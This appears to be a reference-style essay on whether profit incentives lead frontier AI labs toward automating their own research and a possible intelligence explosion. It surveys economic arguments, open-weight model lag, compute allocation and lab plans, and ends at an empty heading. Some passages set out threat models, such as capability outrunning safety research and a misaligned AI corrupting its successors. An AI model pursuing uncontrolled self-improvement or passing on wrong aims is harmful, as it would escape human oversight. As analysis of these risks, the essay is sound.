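# Profit incentives and the likely path of frontier AI capability growth

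## What an intelligence explosion is and what AI companies sell

An intelligence explosion is a runaway rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) in which AI systems improve AI, so that each advance speeds up the next. Nobody has seen one. For most of the idea's history, it was discussed mainly by mathematicians, philosophers and science fiction writers, but it now matters to the plans of large businesses because companies build the most capable AI systems. These companies, called frontier labs, train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and they have to earn money or convince investors that they will. This raises the questions of whether the profit motive makes a company unlikely to set off an intelligence explosion deliberately, and whether the ordinary development of AI that customers will pay for could produce dangerous growth in capability that nobody intended.

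### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing in the Second World War, gave the idea its name. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, held that the survival of humanity depends on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early, and expected such machines to design all the later ones. The reasoning takes four steps:

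1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far outdoes any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he only partly described the repetition in the fourth step. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) explains that one AI system creates a second, which creates a third, and each is better than its maker at intellectual work, including AI research. Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some quotations of the passage omit this condition, but *Good Machine,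 Nice Machine, Superintelligent* by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper includes it in full.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument as a set of premises to find out which one matters most. The first is that AI as intelligent as a human will arrive. The second is that people will soon extend it into AI more intelligent than any human. The third is that this AI will soon lead to systems as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This thesis could be false, in which case machines could keep improving themselves without an explosion. For example, if a 10 percent gain in intelligence yields a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent,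 and so on, the total gain, including the first 10 percent, never exceeds about 21 percent. Chalmers still found the thesis plausible, because small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design.

Each premise in Chalmers's version of the argument is qualified by the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system, human or machine, from using its capacity to build a more intelligent one, such as a war, an energy shortage or a lack of desire to do so. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles were motivational defeaters, where people or machines do not want the next step or act to prevent it. Good's argument concerns what a machine could do, but someone, today usually a company, still has to decide to build the machine, pay for the chips and let it run. The company's desire for profit could be a defeater if an explosion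 looked bad for business, or it could be the reason the company goes ahead. Chalmers recognized the second possibility too, warning that competition, including financial competition, may lead developers to ignore constraints that would slow them down.

### Four terms

People often use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI that does AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) has a table of definitions that distinguishes such ideas. The table omits "recursive self-improvement" because writers use the term so inconsistently. The first row below therefore gives the broad sense that Ord adopts, and the other rows closely follow the paper's definitions.

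| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems do some or all of the work of building better AI systems, which then do that work better still |
| Full automation of AI research | AI systems do all the work of AI researchers and engineers |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress keeps speeding up even when outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power, stop growing |
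| Intelligence explosion | In the strict sense, AI capability goes to infinity in finite time; in the looser sense, it rises at a runaway pace because AI systems improve AI |

Recursive self-improvement in the broad sense is already under way. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude, the AI model of the frontier lab Anthropic, was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, and that its engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. People still ran the research. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, the Anthropic staff who published those figures, reserve the term for AI that has fully automated its own improvement, which is further off. A company can therefore announce that it is heading for recursive self-improvement when, by Ord's usage, it has been doing it for years. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable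 once AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers. Even then, slow adoption or regulation could keep people in the jobs.

Fully automating research would not necessarily speed it up either. If AI systems took over all of a lab's research and exactly matched the people they replaced, at the same cost, the lab would make progress at about the same pace as before. For progress to speed up without more people or chips, each gain has to make the next one come faster, but ideas tend to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Testing new training methods also takes chips, so a lab with unlimited AI scientists could still have to wait for experimental results.

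Economists measure the strength of such links as elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that a 1 percent change in an input causes. If a 1 percent rise in the capability of AI models raises the output of AI research by half a percent, the elasticity is 0.5. Whether progress accelerates depends on all the elasticities in the loop from better algorithms to more capable models and back to better algorithms, so the loop can be too weak to accelerate progress even with no humans in it. Progress might also accelerate while people still work in the labs, because the definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds the number of human researchers fixed but does not require it to be zero.

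Acceleration may not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up the parts of the work it does well until the remaining parts limit overall progress or improvement reaches a ceiling. For example, software that already runs at 50 percent efficiency can at most double its efficiency.

Ord shows mathematically that even lasting acceleration need not take capability to infinity. Suppose the proportional growth rate of capability, *A*, always equals its natural logarithm, log *A*. The growth rate then rises as *A* does, without any outside help. Starting from 2.7, capability reaches about 15 after one unit of time, 1,600 after two and 530 million after three, but it is finite at every date. If the growth rate equalled *A* itself, capability would pass every finite level in less than four tenths of one unit. Only this second kind of growth is an intelligence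 explosion in the strict sense, though the difference would hardly matter to a company or government watching the first kind. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The equations may fit for a while, over a very large range of capability, before some limit slows growth.

Danger can begin well short of that. Ord argues that AI which speeds up AI research would probably accelerate capability growth more than the safety research that must keep pace with it. Jumps in capability from one model to the next would get larger, giving society less chance to learn from the harm that middling models do. A single AI system with the wrong aims could corrupt all its successors. Most of this harm would fall on people who neither own nor run the company. It would be an externality, the economists' term for a harm or benefit to people other than those making the decision. A firm that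 counts only its own gains and losses ignores externalities.

### End, means or by-product

A company might want an intelligence explosion for reasons other than profit. Its founders may believe that vastly more capable AI would cure diseases and end poverty, two possible benefits Chalmers lists, or they may think, as Good did, that humanity needs such machines to survive. A company like this wants money mainly to fund its pursuit of an intelligence explosion.

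A company might also pursue an intelligence explosion as a means to profit. If AI that builds AI gives a firm better models than its rivals, and sooner, then even owners who care only about returns have a reason to want it. Anthropic, which plans to sell shares to the public, is a current example. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's October prospectus, summarizes its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. The summary comes from a critic who thinks the prospectus plays down the danger, but the plan appears in a document meant to inform potential investors.

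One company can have both motives. Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Delaware law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. That wording does not specify which takes priority when these considerations conflict.

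AI companies can also speed up AI research as a by-product of improving what they sell. A company that sells an AI programmer, for example, has a reason to improve it because customers pay more for a better one. Its own engineers use it too, and since much of AI research consists of writing software, the next model arrives sooner. The revenue also buys chips and data for a stronger model, which brings in more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues regard effects of this kind inside a single firm as "self-evidently already occurring". If these effects are strong enough, they could feed a self-sustaining acceleration without anyone in the company having decided to aim for one.

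A firm could deliberately cause an intelligence explosion in order to profit from it. People overlook this case most easily because they tend to assume that a business focused on sales would never cause an explosion on purpose. Evidence that a firm cares about money is evidence against its wanting an explosion for its own sake, but it is not evidence against the firm wanting one to get rich, and may well support that explanation.

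These motives are hard to tell apart from outside because a better AI programmer serves all of them. The differences would show if automating AI research stopped being profitable. A company that wanted automation for its own sake would continue until its money ran out, while one that wanted it for profit would stop. A company heading for an intelligence explosion without intending to would have no plan to abandon, so it would change course only if its customers began to buy something else or if somebody was watching for the danger.

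### The companies and their computing power

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta can fund AI with income from advertising, software, cloud services or goods, and they have popular products to put it in. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling AI. They sell subscriptions to chatbots and coding tools, and they charge other businesses based on how much they use the models.

Some startups exist to build AI that improves itself. Such a firm may have little to sell while it tries, in which case it depends on investors who expect the research to make money eventually. The founders may want self-improving AI for its own sake, while the investors want it for the financial return.

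Developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download the model and run it. The developer cannot withdraw it or charge every user, so it has to earn money in other ways, such as running the model for customers who would rather not run it themselves. Large technology companies sometimes publish weights too, so the groups overlap.

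All of them need compute, the computing power that trains AI models, runs experiments and serves customers. Experiments include the many trial runs that never become a product. Inference means running a trained model, whether to answer a paying customer or to work for the company's own staff and AI agents. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

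An AI company has to divide its compute between selling today's model and building the next one, because a chip cannot run an experiment while it is serving a customer. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log and disclose this division, and gives two invented disclosures as examples. In the first, capabilities research takes 66 percent of the compute. In the second, where the company is deliberately slowing down, capabilities research takes 20 percent and serving customers takes 51 percent.

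Real companies also have to weigh this over time. Customers' payments today help buy the chips for later research, and a firm that neglects research may have nothing customers want next year. Internal inference complicates the choice further, because the same trained model can serve paying customers or write code for its successor. When customers would pay to use every chip a company has, the company gives up a sale each time it keeps one for its own AI agents. The number of chips it keeps is then a rough sign of what it expects AI research to be worth.

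## The case that profit steers companies away from an intelligence explosion

The case that profit steers companies away from an intelligence explosion holds that a chip will usually earn more by serving customers than by doing AI research. It combines arguments that economists and AI researchers made separately, and not always about this question:

1. The money is in broad automation. AI that does ordinary jobs earns more than AI that does research, and AI able to replace researchers could already replace most other workers.
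2. Progress comes in many small pieces from many firms, so no single firm can win a prize big enough to justify a leap.
3. Leads are short. Rivals match a gain within months, and the firm that paid for it keeps little of the profit.
4. Even wide automation raises economic growth slowly, because the tasks that AI cannot do hold back the rest.

If all four premises hold, a profit-seeking company will sell access to its best AI and spend on research only what it needs to keep its customers. This argument rests on costs and revenue, so it does not depend on entrepreneur Richard Socher's further claim that customers reject misaligned AI.

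### Premise 1: broad automation pays more than research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for this premise in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They disputed the view that AI will matter most by advancing research and development, which they found in the writings and interviews of the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

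To estimate how much research contributes to growth, Erdil and Barnett start with a US Bureau of Labor Statistics figure, which credits privately funded research with about 0.2 percentage points of productivity growth a year from 1988 to 2022. They double this to include public research. Output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 percent a year in that period, so research accounts for roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more capital, such as machines and buildings, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. Erdil and Barnett estimate that a 1 percent increase in labor raises output by about 0.6 percent, around five times the effect of a 1 percent increase in research.

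The statistics may understate the benefits of research, because they spread in ways that are hard to trace. Erdil and Barnett therefore also make a much more generous assumption, that research causes all the growth that extra labor and capital don't explain. A 1 percent increase in research spending would then raise output by about 0.3 percent, which is still half the figure for labor.

They next examined what researchers do all day. They took 14 tasks that an official US survey lists for medical scientists and judged which ones need only abstract reasoning, meaning work with language, logic or mathematics. Only six did, including just one of the five most important. The others called for skills such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing long studies. They also used an AI model to sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found that much of the work requires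 either physical presence or complex computer use over long projects. AI that could do all this could also do most ordinary jobs, so its owner would earn more by using it across the economy than by keeping it in a laboratory.

Medical scientists are a poor comparison for AI researchers, though, because AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. Critics of the essay have given other reasons to expect AI companies to automate their own research early. AI researchers are so expensive that even a costly AI system could be worth running in their place. In research, one excellent idea can make up for many failures, while a surgeon has to avoid mistakes every time. Few regulations require a human to do AI research, and the companies know the work well and have years of records to train on.

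Erdil and Barnett can answer that even research done entirely on a computer takes long-term planning and coordination with other people, which AI is worse at than reasoning. Recent evidence partly supports them. Epoch AI gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, to see whether they could automate its staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the answer was "not yet". But Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's new code by June 2026. AI took over a large part of the AI researcher's job well before it could do all of that job, or most other jobs. Erdil and Barnett's argument about timing applies to replacing researchers completely, and a company can profit from using AI in its research long before that.

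Even if Erdil and Barnett are right about the whole economy, one firm could still gain a lot by automating its own research. Their estimate of a fifth measures what research adds to national productivity, but a lab deciding how to use its chips cares about what better research adds to its own profit, and that depends on its rivals. If two labs sell AI office workers and one lab's make slightly fewer mistakes, that lab may win most of the contracts, even though the country's productivity hardly changes. Labs use research to compete for the market in ordinary labor, so the bigger that market is, the more a research lead is worth. Erdil and Barnett's figures for labor can therefore support the opposite conclusion, that a lab should automate its own research.

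Their own business advice leaves this possibility open. They expect labs to earn more for the foreseeable future from agents that browse the web, operate commercial software and do standard office work than from brilliant reasoning models that help biologists and doctors. This compares two products and doesn't cover AI that a lab uses to build its next model. Barnett's replies to critics concern the economy as a whole. He distinguishes research from technological progress, which also depends on infrastructure, tools and routine labor, and maintains that automating research alone would raise output much less than automating labor broadly. A lab's managers could accept all of this and still want to automate their own research better than their competitors do.

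A better reply for defenders of this premise is that a shortage of chips for experiments would hold automated researchers back. Erdil and Barnett note that the compute used for experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing three- to fourfold a year, which suggests the two are linked. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, a shortage of either input limits total output. Nobody has a good estimate for AI research. In US manufacturing, the figure for labor and capital is about 0.7, and Erdil and Barnett calculate that at this value an explosion driven by software alone would stall before efficiency had risen tenfold. They think such an explosion is unlikely but admit that the evidence is low-quality.

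This is a serious reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen, but a weak reason for companies not to try automating research. At the cited growth rates, a fivefold gain in efficiency takes 14 to 18 months, so a lab that achieved it quickly, before its rivals had the same tools, would be more than a year ahead of them.

Erdil and Barnett still predict a "general automation explosion", in which AI spreads through the economy and growth accelerates, perhaps to ten times today's rate or more. They argue that profit steers companies toward this path, which would be slower and more visible than an intelligence explosion, with waves of job losses along the way that would warn the public.

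### Premise 2: no firm makes enough of the whole

The economist Robin Hanson developed this picture of the industry in response to another economist, James Miller, who had modeled the incentives of a firm whose AI might either enrich its investors or destroy the value of money. In a published comment on Miller's *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012), Hanson objected that the model has one firm building an entire AI system in one go, and succeeding too quickly for anyone else to react. He described a more likely arrangement in *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, an interview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. There would be a whole AI industry in which each firm competed with several others to make a small part of the product, and each innovation improved that part only slightly.

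Suppose an AI product has 20 equally important parts. If one firm makes its part 10 percent better, the whole product improves by about half a percent. The firm can charge only for that half percent, and only until another supplier of the same part catches up. To improve the whole product by 10 percent on its own, it would also have to outdo the suppliers of the other 19 parts. No firm in this position can achieve a leap in capability alone, so none has a profit incentive to pursue one.

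Hanson applies the same reasoning to an AI that tries to improve itself. *Miller's Singularity Rising*, his review of Miller's book, quotes Miller's summary of the point, which compares such an AI to some James Bond villains who develop superweapons on private islands. Those plots are absurd because a few henchmen could not out-invent all the weapons developers in the rest of the world. A single AI slightly cleverer than the best human scientist would be in much the same position.

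The AI industry of 2026 only partly fits this description. Different companies design the chips, run the data centers and write the applications. But a frontier lab trains a whole general-purpose model, and a better training method can improve its coding, writing and research at once. There are few such labs. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use but not download, and many open-weight developers. A firm that makes one of four general-purpose models has far more to gain from an improvement than a firm that makes one of 20 parts.

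Hanson's claim about small steps has held up better than the claim about small parts. In late October 2026, no lab was close to outrunning the rest of the world. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the best models from four companies were within five points of one another on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 55, and models from OpenAI and Google scored 53 each.

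Miller conceded in the interview that the history of technology favors Hanson, because an intelligence explosion would break sharply with all of it. Miller still saw a significant chance that AI would go from human level to something vastly smarter within days. The interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, added that the evolution of the human brain is another possible precedent, which some people take as evidence for a rapid explosion. Anyone convinced by that precedent will give little weight to how ordinary industries develop.

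But an explosion in the looser sense could happen across the whole industry. If AI tools help every chip designer, data supplier and model developer make their small improvements sooner, and those improvements lead to better tools, progress can accelerate without any firm making a large leap, winning a large prize or outpacing all the others. Hanson's picture is good evidence that no company will race ahead alone, but much weaker evidence about how fast the industry as a whole will move.

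Hanson also thought that ownership matters, because public companies mostly make investments that poorly informed stock traders can judge. An ambitious, risky AI project is therefore more likely to come from a private firm. According to figures in the comment on Miller, a controlling shareholder manages 83 percent of private firms in the United States, and private firms respond 3.5 times as strongly as public ones to changes in investment opportunities. Hanson found this reassuring, because an owner in control would think about outcomes in which money loses its value. It also means that the pressure for predictable returns is weakest on founder-controlled startups, some of which exist to build self-improving AI.

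### Premise 3: rivals soon catch up

Erdil and Barnett noted that most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the company that pays for it. Open-weight models are a good test of how quickly that benefit spreads in AI, because once a free model matches a paid one, any business with enough chips can offer the same service.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models lag closed ones by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached an open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag has not steadily shrunk or grown. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its own. Earlier, the gap in ability was much wider. In *are open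 models catching up*, a comparison by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, Llama-2-70B scored little more than half as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 was within two points of GPT-4o.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier depend on the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026 on its index of general capability. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind. Earlier that year, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a cybersecurity gap of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten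 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Public scores may therefore understate the gap. Even so, nearly all these estimates fall between three and ten months.

An advance is worth less to a company when rivals can match it quickly. Suppose an advance costs $500 million and brings in an extra $100 million a month until rivals match it. A year's lead would bring in $1.2 billion, but a three-month lead would bring in only $300 million, which is less than the advance cost. A company that thought this way would let others do the expensive research and then copy their results.

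That calculation holds only if a company that skips the advance keeps its existing business. But imitators would match its current model within months and charge less. Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison. If skipping the advance would cost the company more than $200 million in lost customers and lower prices, the $500 million advance is worth buying even with a three-month lead. Interconnects describes such a market, where the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible and open-weight models are always catching up. The leaders can charge high prices only for tasks that other companies' models can't do yet.

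An established lab with billions in revenue is likely to be driven more by fear of falling behind than by the small reward for each capability advance, and a short lead gives it more reason to accelerate. A startup with no sales has no revenue to protect, so the prospect of imitation should discourage it from accelerating, unless it expects its leap to be too big or too fast for rivals to copy.

A company that speeds up its research could widen its lead in capability even if its imitators stay the same number of days behind. On the index Raschka used, the best closed model had 368 points on December 3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level closed models had passed 93 days earlier. If closed models had improved twice as fast over those 93 days and Kimi had remained 93 days behind, the gap would have doubled from 31 points to about 62.

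Companies can also limit the copying. Raschka points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Imitators learn most from a model they can use, so a lab worried about copying has a reason to keep its best model for its own researchers and sell a weaker one. Leakage then encourages the internal use of AI that, according to this premise, it should discourage. Closed labs may also find advantages that are hard to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they could pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from users, which a developer without many users cannot do. Serving customers would then be part of the research.

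### Premise 4: weak links slow the economy down

The last premise concerns how much there is to gain. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat the economy as a set of essential tasks, some of which machines can do while people do the rest. The tasks are "weak links", meaning that doing one task very well does not make up for doing another badly.

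In mathematical terms, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. If it is one half and there are two equally weighted tasks, total output *Y* is given by 1/*Y* = 1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂, where *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the outputs of the two tasks. If both tasks produce 10 units, the total is 5. If AI makes the output of one task infinite, the total rises only to 10. More generally, if tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy's costs become infinitely productive, total output at this elasticity is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*). Software makes up about 2 percent of US output, so infinitely productive software would raise the total by about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti put all the thinking work that a person could do at a computer at a third of the economy, so making that work infinitely productive would raise the total by 50 percent.

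Jones and Tonetti then let automation continue. Automation produces more ideas, which lead to further automation in both research and production. In the January 2026 version of the paper, they found that output per person would be only 4 percent higher in 2040 than if growth had stayed at its initial rate, and 19 percent higher in 2060. If AI also made research 25 percent more productive from the start, the gain after 20 years would be 22 percent.

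Growth in the main January scenario eventually explodes in the strict mathematical sense, but it takes so long that people living in that economy might notice little. In a simplified version of the model, doubling income raises the growth rate by about a third. Growth starts at 1.4 percent a year, so the first doubling of income takes about 43 years, and income becomes infinite after 178 years.

The January paper said its numbers would change because they relied on ChatGPT's estimates of when machines took over each task. In the March version, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation, but incomes become infinite around 2060 if AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast. Both scenarios include the weak links, and the result depends on which of these patterns AI follows. By July,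 the fastest scenario had growth reaching 13 percent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

Several critics think the model leaves out what is new about AI. Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the model has a single stock of ideas, so it treats a better way to train AI the same as a better way to build cars and cannot represent AI research that speeds up AI research in particular. It also spreads innovation evenly across tasks, although firms have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks, and it has no digital workers whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population. Bayesian Investor expects AI and general-purpose robots to outperform people by about 2030 at every task that growth requires. Human labor would then stop being the weak link, although energy or something else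 might take its place. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites another growth model in which explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Jones and Tonetti can reply that people have been automating tasks for centuries, always with good reason to tackle the bottlenecks, and that growth has stayed fairly steady. Their examples of work likely to need people for decades include running a kindergarten class and calming a patient with dementia through the night. But AI research can accelerate without automating either, so their model is more convincing about national income than about what happens inside a lab. Coey's point about bottlenecks also helps the wider case, because if the profits lie in removing bottlenecks across the economy, companies have a strong reason to build AI for ordinary work, as Erdil and Barnett say.

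Slow growth would restrain the labs mainly by limiting their revenue. If customers can use AI only as fast as they can reorganize around it, they will buy less of it, and investors will have less reason to fund the next training run. But the United States produces roughly $30 trillion of goods and services a year. Four percent of that is more than $1 trillion, and a lab could grow very rich on a small part of it.

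National income is also a poor measure of what AI can do. An AI system could become far better than any person at programming while other tasks held economic growth close to its usual rate. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may even bring the dangers forward while they delay the benefits, because breaking one link is enough to break a chain. Someone could misuse an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory before AI had automated the rest of the economy.

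## The case that profit rewards building AI that builds AI

The opposing view is that automating AI research would itself be profitable. A lab spends heavily on researchers and on the chips for their experiments, and it competes for customers on the quality of its models. AI that could do the research would make each improvement cheaper and bring the next model sooner, so a company that cared only about money would want it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that companies may well automate AI research before most other work, partly because this "would offer a major competitive edge in the AI industry". Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who are in a position to help make this prediction come true.

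### How automated research would pay

An experiment at Anthropic suggests how much AI could save on research labor. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Clark, reports that the company gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant performing only as well as the weak supervisor alone, and 100 percent meant matching the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in roughly a week. The agents reached 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. Their result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale commercial models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents therefore replaced only part of a researcher's job, though they did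 that part very cheaply.

Automation could also give a lab more research than it could get by hiring people. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems became expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one company's present compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, which is more than there are to hire.

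A lab that automates its research may still end up spending more on it in total, because the agents and their experiments both need chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about the company's own research, reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the 90th-percentile researcher more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million per person, respectively. Total spending can rise even as automation lowers the cost of each result, because a lab competing with others will use the savings to get more results.

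Some of those results reduce the compute bill. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against expecting similar gains in real training, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is. But even a 1 percent efficiency gain would save almost $100 million a quarter for a company that spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure.

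Speed matters because rivals catch up quickly. In the earlier example, an advance costs $500 million and brings in an extra $100 million a month until rivals match it three months later. A lab that makes one such advance every six months is ahead for half the year and brings in an extra $600 million. If it makes one every three months, it is ahead all year and brings in an extra $1.2 billion, but the four advances cost $2 billion. Automation could make research both faster and less expensive. If it cut the cost of each advance to $200 million, each one would bring in $100 million more than it cost, even without counting the customers it keeps from leaving, and the lab would want as many as it could get.

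If every lab automates at the same rate, however, none gains a lasting lead, and much of the saving may go to customers as lower prices. Each lab would still have to keep automating, because a lab that stopped would do slower and more expensive research than its competitors. Anthropic makes a similar point about pausing AI development, warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

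### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they intend

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. It says it has already met an earlier goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. By "research intern" it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

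OpenAI gives two main reasons for its plan to build an automated researcher by a set deadline. Automated research could lower the cost of advanced AI so that people worldwide can benefit from it, and it could help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Lowering the cost would also be good business for OpenAI, which sells AI. OpenAI adds that these reasons do not necessarily make rapid recursive self-improvement a good idea. But it also calls progress toward an "aligned" form of recursive self-improvement important for its mission, so it has a conditional ambition to go beyond the automated researcher.

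A timeline in Anthropic's essay shows how the company's staff have worked, from writing all their own code to delegating hours of work to AI agents. The last entry, dated "20XX?" and headed "Closing the loop", describes a future in which agents can build and train models themselves, so that Claude continuously improves Claude. The essay says this is not inevitable. A month earlier, Clark had put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at better than 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

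In June, closing the loop was a possibility, but by October Mowshowitz summarized it as Anthropic's core business plan. He found a claim in the prospectus that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop. This may be partly a legal precaution, since a prospectus has to warn buyers how the business could fail. But Anthropic would have little reason to warn investors about failing to close the loop if it didn't intend to close it.

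People who buy the shares will have little power to change the plan. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board.

Both companies also warn the public about self-improving AI. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) points out that they are working to build the same technology. Competition can explain this without anyone being insincere. Anthropic argues that if one lab paused alone, another would take the lead, and the wider deliberation that society needs still would not happen. A company that believes this can think the technology is dangerous and still have a commercial reason to build it first.

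### Startups with little else to sell

OpenAI and Anthropic would have reason to improve their models even if self-improving AI were impossible. Startups founded to build it have much less other business to rely on, so their funding better indicates what investors think the idea is worth.

Recursive Superintelligence is trying to get AI to do the work of AI researchers. Richard Socher, its chief executive, founded it with seven others, including Yuandong Tian, a former research director at Meta. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself* that the company raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company, led the round with the investment firm Greycroft. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also invested, AMD through its venture arm. They have an extra reason to invest, because AI companies need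 chips whether or not their research succeeds.

Recursive has released Flint, a 40-billion-parameter coding model that Socher said people can run on their own laptops. He presented the model as a way to calm fears about the company's work. Flint is open source, so users do not have to pay Recursive for it, and the company's $4.65 billion valuation depends on what its research might produce later.

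Several other startups have raised money on the same idea. Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), an October article on a Chinese business news site, reported that more than $3 billion had been invested in self-improving AI over six months, and more than $5 billion since the start of the year. Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in its first round. Its founder, David Silver, was a central developer of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Discovery Loop, co-founded by Google DeepMind's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, raised $1 billion. Mirendil was discussing a valuation of $5 billion, up from $1 billion a quarter earlier. In China, one company raised nearly 400 million yuan within three months of its founding, and a Shanghai government fund has backed several others.

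Huxiu describes investors who worry that training larger models on more data is bringing smaller gains, and who see self-improvement as the boldest alternative. They want to buy in while prices are low, and they treat the research as the product. But no company had fully automated self-improvement by October, and Recursive had not shown a result that outsiders could verify.

Investors can find such a company attractive even if they expect it to fail. Suppose they think Recursive has a 5 percent chance of becoming worth $200 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected value is then $10 billion, more than twice what they paid for it. The funding shows that investors will pay for an attempt at self-improving AI, but it is weak evidence that the attempt will work.

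### Is the talk of self-improvement only marketing?

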